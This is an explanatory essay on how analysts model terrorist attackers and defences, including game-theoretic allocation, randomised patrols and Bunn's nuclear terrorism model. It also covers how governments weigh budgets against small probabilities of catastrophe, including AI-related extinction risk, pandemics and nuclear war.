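Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply with counterexamples. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. He chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked highest never happen. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they think most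 likely to succeed, in which case even a ranking drawn at random would come true.

Ezell and Collins, two of the formula's defenders, replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that the critics' toy examples did not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim.

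The counterexamples show that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but they do not establish how often this happens in practice or whether a game-theoretic model would do better with the same poor data. Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability can reflect beliefs about an attacker's reasoning. But the analyst then needs a separate probability for each defence under consideration, which a single threat score for each target does not provide.

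Brown and Cox have less faith in experts. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of what other nations, combatants and political leaders will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a Pentagon system for predicting political crises. Its developers found that naive models could nearly reach the targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, largely by assuming that recent conditions would continue. Such a model is right in most months but misses the start of every new conflict.

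### When the attacker knows more

An attacker may also find things out before he acts. In Brown and Cox's main example, he can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills one million people if the defender does nothing. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

If the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, the defender has reason to protect against plan A too, even though B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. There is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B would fail, in which case he tries A. Protecting against both plans saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. The table gives the expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions.

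| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Deaths if the defender protects against B | Deaths if the defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that defence is to protect against both plans, with 144,000 deaths at worst instead of 342,000. But protecting against both doubles the expected deaths if the attacker cannot find out anything useful, so good evidence about what he can learn would be valuable.

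They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he may then give up. Their own numbers contradict this if risk means expected deaths. With that research, the chance of an attack falls to 72%, but every attack succeeds, whereas an attacker who can find out nothing useful succeeds only 60% of the time.

Past success rates can similarly mislead because the attackers know which of their own members carried out each attack. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did. From these rates alone, a defender could mistakenly conclude that it should strengthen its protection against type A.

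| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attacks | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are easier for both groups, and look harder in the combined record only because ordinary members carried out nearly all of them. Extra protection against type A could push elite members towards type B and nearly double their success rate.

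### When a target is too well protected

The models so far assume that the attacker and defender value the targets in the same way. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model that Bier built with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the two may value targets differently. The defender has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values. A famous monument, for instance, may attract terrorists more than its economic value would suggest.

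The attacker in this model sees the defences, multiplies each target's value to him by the chance of success, and attacks the target with the highest result. Strengthening one target therefore makes an attack on the others more likely, so a target can be too secure. Suppose the attacker values two buildings equally, but the defender would lose 20 if the first fell and 100 if the second did. An attack on the second has a 50% chance of success, which the defender cannot reduce. If an attack on the first has a 40% chance of success, the attacker chooses the second, and the expected loss is 50. If the defender relaxes security at the first until the chance of success there is 60%, the attacker chooses the first, and the expected loss falls to 12.

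A real defender would rarely be sure enough of an attacker's preferences to use a building as bait. The more practical lesson is that owners who each protect their own building have reason to ignore the risk they shift onto their neighbours. Bier finds that it is better for a central authority to decide security spending with all the targets in mind, and that it may be right to leave some undefended.

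After 2001, the US Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of the grant money for terrorism preparedness, so about 40% of the total went out in equal shares regardless of size or risk. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official from a rural county in Washington State said the county was receiving equipment that it would not use and that Seattle, "where the real threat is", could have used.

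Bier also finds that the defender should usually reveal to the attacker how it has allocated its defences, because defences can steer him away from a valuable target only if he knows about them. This assumes that he already knows what the defender values. If he does not, he could take heavy security as a sign that a building is important.

### Defences can change how hard attackers try

An attacker can also change how much effort he puts in. In Zhuang and Bier's model, stronger defences can make him try harder to compensate, or give up because the attack is no longer worth the trouble.

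A simple formula that meets the model's main assumptions shows how both can happen. Suppose the attacker's chance of success is his effort divided by the sum of his effort and the defence, with both measured in the same units. If success is worth W to him and the defence is d, he gains most when:

effort = √(W × d) − d

| Defence, when success is worth 100 | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
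|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When the defence rises from 4 to 25, the attacker increases his effort from 16 to 25. An analyst who assumed fixed effort would predict that the attack has a 39% chance of success, but the true figure is 50%. When the defence rises from 25 to 64, the attacker reduces his effort, and his chance of success falls to 20%. It would have been 28% if his effort had stayed at 25. Assuming fixed effort therefore overstates the benefit of the first increase in defence and understates the benefit of the second.

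Attackers' responses to defences complicate any comparison between counterterrorism and protection from floods or earthquakes. Engineers can estimate a levee's benefit without predicting an adversary's response. Zhuang and Bier know of only one earlier rigorous model that divides a budget between terrorism and natural disasters while allowing for the attacker's response, an exploratory one by Powell. They offer their own model for qualitative insight only, because its inputs are hard to estimate in practice.

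### Evidence that attackers switch

In 1993, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published the best-known test of whether attackers switch methods when security improves. Using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, they looked for changes after governments introduced new security measures. After American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying embassies reduced hostage-taking inside them but eventually led to more assassinations.

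This is good evidence that protecting one kind of target can increase attacks on others. It does not prove that the would-be hijackers themselves became kidnappers, since the data record attacks and not individual decisions. Nor does it show that the metal detectors were a mistake. That depends on how many attacks moved and how harmful the new ones were:

net benefit per attack prevented = loss avoided − (share of attacks that move × loss per attack elsewhere)

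Suppose screening stops ten groups from each carrying out a hijacking that would cost $50 million. If four of the groups each carry out a kidnapping that costs $30 million instead, screening reduces losses by $500 million − $120 million, or $380 million. If all ten switch to attacks that cost $60 million each, the country is $100 million worse off. Screening reduces losses whenever the replacement attacks are less harmful than the hijackings and no more numerous.

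This is encouraging for catastrophic threats. A group that cannot get a nuclear weapon may use a truck bomb instead, and a country that causes this switch has avoided nearly all the harm. Bier suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of a successful defence. But they could also occur because nobody was capable of a large attack even without the defence, so they are weak evidence either way.

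### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

A defender cannot always divide protection into fractions. A single team with a sniffer dog can only be at one terminal at a time, but it can spend 71% of days at terminal A and 29% at terminal B, in an order that nobody can predict. An attacker who watches for months may learn these percentages, but he still does not know where the team will be tomorrow. His expected gain in the two-target example is still 28.6. If the team followed a regular schedule, he could attack B on a day when the dog was at A.

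Los Angeles International Airport adopted this approach with ARMOR, a program that generates random schedules for road checkpoints and patrols. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) lists related systems. IRIS schedules air marshals, GUARDS was developed to help allocate security staff across more than 400 American airports, and PROTECT plans Coast Guard patrols. Computer scientists call the models behind these systems security games. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, which the attacker observes before choosing a target.

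ARMOR's developers tested it mainly by simulation and found that its schedules, which favour the more valuable targets, did better than giving every target the same chance of a patrol. These tests measured performance against an attacker who behaved as the model assumed, not how many real attacks the patrols prevented. Serious attacks on any one airport are so rare that comparing their number before and after ARMOR was introduced would take decades. The airport's use of the program shows that the method is practical, but provides little evidence of how much risk the patrols removed.

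Liu and colleagues also used simulation for their own model, which they designed for settings such as data centres with tens of thousands of servers. Their main criticism is that most earlier security games leave out the resources that attackers and defenders use whenever they act. A model that ignores these resources can help schedule an existing patrol but cannot show whether the patrol is worth having.

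### Guarding targets or finding attackers

In Bier's model, as the number of targets grows, the defender can cost-effectively reduce the chance of a successful attack only if the number of valuable targets stays limited.

Suppose a country has 1,000 equally attractive shopping centres, and guarding one costs $1 million a year and halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. Guarding 100 costs $100 million and achieves nothing against a strategic attacker, who picks one of the other 900. Guarding all 1,000 halves the risk but costs $1 billion. An investigative team that costs $100 million and stops one plot in five cuts the risk by 20%, whichever centre the plotters target.

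This strengthens the case for spending on the FBI rather than on guards and scanners. Bier cites the statistician David Banks's suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular kinds of attack. The value of intelligence still depends on whether investigators can pick out a few plotters among many harmless suspects.

Controlling materials can work even when investigators do not know who the attackers are. Someone planning a nuclear attack could choose from hundreds of cities, but very few places hold the material for a bomb, so guarding those places protects every city at once. Bier similarly writes that nobody would spend the whole security budget on defending against smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers may have no access to the virus. Controls on materials do much less against attacks with knives, vehicles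 or ordinary guns, which people can get almost anywhere.

Governments relied on threats of retaliation during the Cold War, but Keohane and Zeckhauser argue in *Ecology of Terror Defense* that such threats can no longer be the main way to contain terrorist enemies. Zhuang and Bier list other ways to discourage an attack: reducing terrorists' capacity, making targets less attractive, and raising the opportunity cost (what an attacker gives up by attacking).

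Brown and Cox put more weight on resilience, which means designing systems to keep working or recover quickly after damage. For an electricity grid, they argue, the important question is whether losing a substation would cause a widespread blackout like the accidental one in the northeastern United States in 2003. A more resilient grid also holds up better in storms, so the defender benefits even if no attack comes. They warn that federal support for terrorism insurance may reduce resilience and leave more attractive targets, because owners who expect compensation have less reason to make their property resilient.

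### Attackers who make mistakes or want something else

Many of these models assume that attackers calculate correctly. Liu and colleagues relax this with a quantal response model, in which an attacker usually chooses the better target but sometimes makes a mistake. In its standard form, the chance that he chooses target i is:

e^(λ × gain from i) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × gain) over all targets

The number λ measures how well the attacker chooses. If it is zero, he picks at random, and as it grows he becomes more likely to pick the best target. In the two-target example, an attacker with a λ of 0.05 would attack an unprotected B about 88% of the time when A is fully protected. Against this attacker, the defender should raise A's share of the protection from 71% to about 78%, which lowers the expected loss from 28.6 to 27.6. The gain is small, so the original split is still a good choice against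 an attacker who makes mistakes like these.

Wrong assumptions about what the attacker wants can lead to larger losses. Suppose he still values A at 100 but values B at 120 because it is a famous symbol, while the defender would still lose only 40 there. If the defender knows this, it can give A just over 45% of the protection and B the rest. The attacker will still prefer B, where the expected loss is about 18. But if the defender is wrong and the attacker values B at 40, he will attack A, and the expected loss will be nearly 55. With the original split, the defender's expected loss is 28.6 whatever the attacker wants.

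Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, is a way to choose between defences without knowing exactly how the attacker will decide. The analyst models the attacker's decision and assigns probabilities to the values, beliefs and resources the attacker might have. A computer then draws thousands of hypothetical attackers from these probabilities and calculates which target each would choose against a given defence. The share who choose each target is used as the probability of an attack on it. The analyst repeats this for each defence and recommends the one with the lowest expected loss.

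In the example with the famous symbol, suppose the attacker values B at either 120 or 40. The defender should move protection to B only if it is more than 71% sure that the attacker values B at 120. Otherwise it should keep the original split. Intelligence about what the attacker wants is therefore worth paying for only if it could move the defender's confidence across that threshold.

The method still depends on expert judgment. If analysts have never thought of an attacker's real aim, none of the simulated attackers will have it. Modelling an attacker also requires guesses about what he believes the defender will do, which may depend on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and analysts have to end this chain of guesses at some point. Bier's model leaves out computer hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge. Stronger defences, which would send most strategic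 attackers elsewhere, could make these hackers more likely to attack.

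## How small a probability can justify a large budget?

A defender must estimate the chance that anyone attacks at all, even if it can predict which target an attacker would choose. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the case for a large budget depends on multiplying a small, uncertain chance by an enormous loss.

### How small chances add up

If each of N adversaries independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

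1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows what happens when each adversary has a 0.1% chance per year, as in the running example.

| Adversaries | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Expected number of catastrophes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

When the chance of a catastrophe is small, it is roughly N × p, so halving the number of adversaries roughly halves it. Once a catastrophe is nearly certain, though, going from 10,000 adversaries to 5,000 lowers the chance only to 99.3%. The expected number of catastrophes still falls from ten to five, which is a great benefit if each one destroys part of a city. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, which can happen only once, halving the number of adversaries achieves almost nothing. To get the chance back to 9.5%, a government would have to stop 99% of the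 10,000 adversaries.

The formula also assumes that the adversaries' chances are independent, which matters more as their number grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a workable method of attack exists. If it does, each adversary has a 1% chance per year of succeeding with it, and if it does not, nobody can succeed. Each adversary's overall chance is still 0.1%. But with 10,000 adversaries, the chance of a catastrophe this year is about 10%, because at least one of them will almost certainly succeed if the method exists.

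### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) uses a version of this formula that counts attempts instead of adversaries. In its numerical example, two groups want a nuclear weapon and are capable enough to have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a bomb or the material for one, so there are 0.6 attempts a year on average. A group can try four routes.

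| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding the results gives a 20% chance that an attempt obtains a bomb or enough material. The group then has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. An attempt therefore leads to an explosion with a probability of 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70, or 5.6%, and the yearly chance of an explosion somewhere in the world is:

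1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%

Over ten years, this adds up to 29%. Bunn puts the loss at $4 trillion, including some of the wider economic and political effects, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade, or more than $100 billion a year.

Bunn calls these inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, also found the calculation plausible. One input, the yearly chance that a group attempts to acquire a weapon or material, has some basis in history. Bunn counts three to six known attempts over 15 years, which suggests a yearly chance of 10% to 20% for each of two groups. He uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year risk to between 11% and 21%.

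No terrorist has detonated a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since the article appeared. But at 3.4% a year, the chance of 20 years without an attack is about 50%, so this is only weak evidence that Bunn's figure was too high.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Bunn calculates that the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14% if better security at nuclear sites halved the success rate of thefts, cut the success rate of black market purchases by 40%, and discouraged a fifth of all attempts. He also considers a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. He reports that this would lower the risk to 9.4%, but his calculation uses the 3.4% yearly chance instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The correct figure is about 15%, so the two policies are about equally effective in this model.

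Bunn expects thieves to look for the weakest sites, so a modest investment in a few places could remove much of the risk. Some research reactors with bomb-grade uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. He also warns that groups may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, which would make adequate protection much more expensive.

### Mueller's chain of steps

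Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* that terrorists would have to succeed at every one of many steps to carry out a nuclear attack. If there are 20 steps and each has a 50% chance of success, about one attempt in a million succeeds. With Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and $4 trillion loss, the expected annual loss would then be about $2.4 million, and a budget of that size would hardly pay for guards at a few sites.

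However, the result is very sensitive to the chance of success at each step. At 80% per step, the chance of completing all 20 is 1.2%, and at 90% it is 12%. Bunn's 5.6% corresponds to about 87% per step. So he and a sceptic could agree on the list of steps and still reach very different conclusions about the risk.

They could also disagree about whether the steps are independent. A group with money, skilled engineers and good secrecy is likely to do well at most of them. Suppose half of all groups have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. A randomly chosen group then has a 50% chance of completing the first step and about a 6% chance of completing all 20, because the competent groups complete all 20 about 12% of the time. Assuming independence and raising 50% to the 20th power would understate the risk about 60,000-fold.

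The main factual dispute is over what happens after terrorists obtain nuclear material. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Bunn and Wier (2006) accept that a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they see little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with a stolen bomb or enough material would fail to use it. In Bunn's example, such a group has a 28% chance of causing an explosion. Someone who expects many more obstacles after the theft would use a much lower figure.

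At the low estimate, a large budget is not justified, but cheap measures might be. Bunn notes that even a 1% risk over ten years, far below the figure in his own example, would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year.

### When dangerous capabilities get cheaper

Bunn could assume that very few groups were able to attempt nuclear terrorism. The number of adversaries may be harder to limit when the dangerous item is an AI capability. Sytsma's RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after someone demonstrates it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, and knowledge spreads.

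In Sytsma's framework, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth having, and their number rises further above what the authorities will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy never changes, and enforcing them may eventually cost more than governments can sustain. Sytsma finds that this kind of failure occurs only when three conditions hold at once, two of which policy can influence.

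An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce, and the cost halves every year. Ten actors would pay $1 billion for it, 100 would pay $100 million, and 1,000 would pay $10 million. The cost takes about 3.3 years to fall tenfold, so the number of buyers grows from ten to 1,000 in less than seven years. Most would have harmless purposes, but if each had an average 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would rise from about 1% to 63%.

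If export controls make the capability ten times more expensive, they delay each stage by 3.3 years but do not prevent it. The controls mostly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth the price, so they may do little to stop a rich state that values it highly. If monitoring costs $10 million per actor, the yearly bill rises from $100 million to $10 billion as the number of buyers grows.

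Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing can delay the spread of an AI capability but may not contain it permanently. Governments can extend the delay by choosing forms of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. They should use the delay to build defences and safeguards, especially controls on whatever else an actor needs to cause harm with the capability. For a biological weapon, these might be controls on laboratory materials, which could remain scarce after the AI model has become cheap.

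This advice resembles the case for guarding nuclear material instead of every city. The advice would help less against attacks that require no scarce resources, such as some cyberattacks. A stylised framework alone is also not enough to estimate how long a particular control will last, which depends on how fast costs fall and how many actors want the capability.

### Jones on what a 1% risk of death is worth

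An analyst can turn a probability of catastrophe into a budget by putting a dollar value on the lives at risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk once, so people could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over 10 to 20 years, it would come to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones notes that the Covid-19 pandemic posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people cut back economic activity in response. He accepts that this was not necessarily the right amount to give up.

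The calculation so far assumes that money can remove all of the risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones models a person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The person chooses the spending x that maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and β × V is the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the benefit of consumption by exactly as much as it raises the expected value of the future. Jones rearranges this condition as:

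share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones concludes that spending about that share of GDP could be worthwhile.

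His full model gives much larger figures. In the base case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending all of GDP for one year would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would remove less than the one before. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

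| Change from the base case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
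| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

The base case gives a budget nearly nine times the 1.8% from the simple formula, mostly because it assumes that spending is more effective (0.275 at the best level of spending, instead of 0.01). But more effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the base case, because less money is enough.

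Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best budget was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and reduced the share of simulations with a best budget of zero to 13%.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar returns less than a dollar. In the base case, the first dollar returns roughly three dollars. It would return about 60 cents if spending were five times less effective, and about 30 cents if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. So the model does not support heavy spending on every small risk of extinction. But it may undervalue small budgets, because its smooth curve for the whole economy's spending could miss a few cheap measures that are worth buying even when the risk is 0.1%.

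### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Jones asks what share of the economy should go towards reducing one danger. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley examine a particular set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

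"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion people out of a world population of nine billion, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

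Shulman and Thornley estimate that their measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. These include better protective equipment, vaccines against the most threatening families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They assume that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

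- The risk to each American falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces its value to $646 billion.

The package passes the test even though the calculation counts only American lives and uses a low value for each. The paper's best estimate is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the government's main value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

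Shulman and Thornley do not rely on the value of future generations. About 80% of the American life-years in their calculation belong to people who are already alive. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never be born. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this.

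The average return on the package does not show the large differences between its parts. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the projected cost, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, although AI makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. If lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the AI spending would pay for itself by lowering that chance by about one in 65,000, while the pandemic spending would need to lower it by about one in 2,200, unless it also brings other benefits.

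### Guesses about risk and effectiveness

The most obvious objection is that nobody measured these probabilities. Bunn reports that informed observers put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years anywhere from 1% to 50%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly when the wording of the questions changed slightly. Ord's figure for AI also refers to catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential, and some of these might not kill five billion people.

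Uncertainty about the risk is not a reason to treat it as zero. If a government thinks there is a 90% chance that a danger is negligible and a 10% chance that it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is still 0.1%. A government can also avoid choosing a single risk estimate by using break-even analysis, which finds how much a program must reduce the risk to justify its cost. With the cautious values for lives and discounting, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 3% of their estimate of the total risk.

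The package's effect on the risk is harder to establish than the risk itself. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this a low bar, but the exercise only restates their assumption. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in 10,000 would value the package at about $65 billion and reject it at $400 billion. Jones's model has the same weakness, and it also assumes that spending never increases the risk, though safety research could help developers build more dangerous systems.

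For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley offer a better argument, based on past events rather than a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Researchers have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so the yearly chance of one is about 1%. If the proposed measures cut this to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they would cost. However, nobody has shown that the measures would cut the risk by a fifth, and one event per century is a rough estimate.

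### Cheaper ways to save lives

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a fixed budget. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion for 181,500 American lives saved, or about $2.2 million per life. If a road safety programme could save lives for $1 million each, a government that could afford only one of the two should choose the road safety programme. The comparison changes if foreign lives count too, because lowering the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of five million lives worldwide, at about $80,000 each.

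Health policy often uses a stricter standard than road safety. American researchers commonly cite a limit of $50,000 for each additional year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley argue that this figure dates from the mid-1990s and has no particular moral basis. Raising it to $100,000 to reflect inflation and economic growth makes the package worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, the whole package would fail under the cautious assumption of a 0.1-point reduction, though they believe many of its parts would pass.

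A government that can raise more money can fund both the roads and the package, as long as each is worth more than it costs. This is the usual reply to the objection, and it works well when the projects are small compared with the economy.

### Should tiny probabilities count in full?

Ranking threats by expected loss means treating a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths as equivalent to one certain death. Many people find this hard to accept, and it seems to leave policy open to manipulation, because anyone who wants money can describe a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it appears to justify the request. As with Weitzman's theorem, the argument can justify any budget if the possible loss has no limit.

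A rule of ignoring every probability below some threshold gives different results depending on how one divides up the risk. Bunn's 3.4% yearly risk is less than one in 10,000 on any given day, but no sensible government would ignore it every day for that reason. The same problem arises when one divides up spending. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by one in 1,000, each $1 million of it lowers the risk by one in 400 million on average. Ignoring each million because its effect is tiny would rule out the whole package.

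A limit on the possible loss works better. If policymakers count only the 330 million people now living in the United States and value each life at $11.8 million, the largest possible loss of life is about $3.9 quadrillion. A smaller reduction in the risk is then worth proportionally less.

| Fall in the chance that everyone in the United States dies | Most the reduction is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.9 trillion |
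| 1 in 1 million | $3.9 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $3.9 million |

On this basis, a one-off budget of $100 billion has to lower the chance of such a disaster by at least one in 39,000. A proposal that lowers it by only one in a billion cannot justify a large budget. Including foreigners or future generations would raise the limit, and including every person who might ever live could raise it so far that tiny probabilities would again justify large budgets.

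Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction in risk that lowers each American's chance of death over the decade by about one in 1,800, or one in 18,000 a year on average. That is not tiny by the standards of safety policy. Studies of what people will pay for safety often use a change of one in 10,000 in a year, which is less than twice as large.

Very small estimates also deserve suspicion because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates that a 20-step nuclear plot has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but there is a 1% chance that the analyst is wrong and every step is 90% likely to succeed. The plot's overall chance is then about one in 800, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analyst is wrong. The same doubt applies to claims that a programme would reduce a risk, since the programme may do nothing.

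### When several catastrophes compete for one budget

The advice to fund every project that is worth more than it costs fails when the projects are very large. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two catastrophes that will both happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% at that date.

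Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one of these catastrophes, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But paying for one project leaves society with less to spend, which makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Martin and Pindyck assume that halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to that person. They score each outcome as the negative of the sum of 1 ÷ consumption at the two dates, so a score closer to zero is better.

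| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption at the future date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one is best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither. Society would pay at most 60% of its consumption to prevent both, not 80%. Once it has given up 40% for the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of what remains, less than its 35% cost.

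Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list can also fail to find the best plan. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society would pay up to 50% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, and preventing it would cost 33%. Society would pay up to 37.5% to prevent each of two others, which would cost 20% each. If it could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two. In general, planners have to compare every combination of projects.

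Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for a severe pandemic, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Considered alone, each was worth the cost of preventing. Considered together, with the same assumption about the value of an extra dollar, society should prevent all except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If an extra dollar gains value much faster as people get poorer, society should prevent climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Nuclear terrorism is worth preventing in both cases, at an assumed cost of 3% of consumption forever.

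These inputs are as uncertain as any in the field. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck averaged a forecast of 50% over ten years with others of around 5%, and they call their numbers "speculative and largely illustrative". Their result also has limits. The ordinary test still works if the projects are small and there are not too many of them, and it works even for large projects if halving consumption only doubles the value of an extra dollar. A project that costs more than it is worth on its own never becomes worthwhile as part of a larger set.

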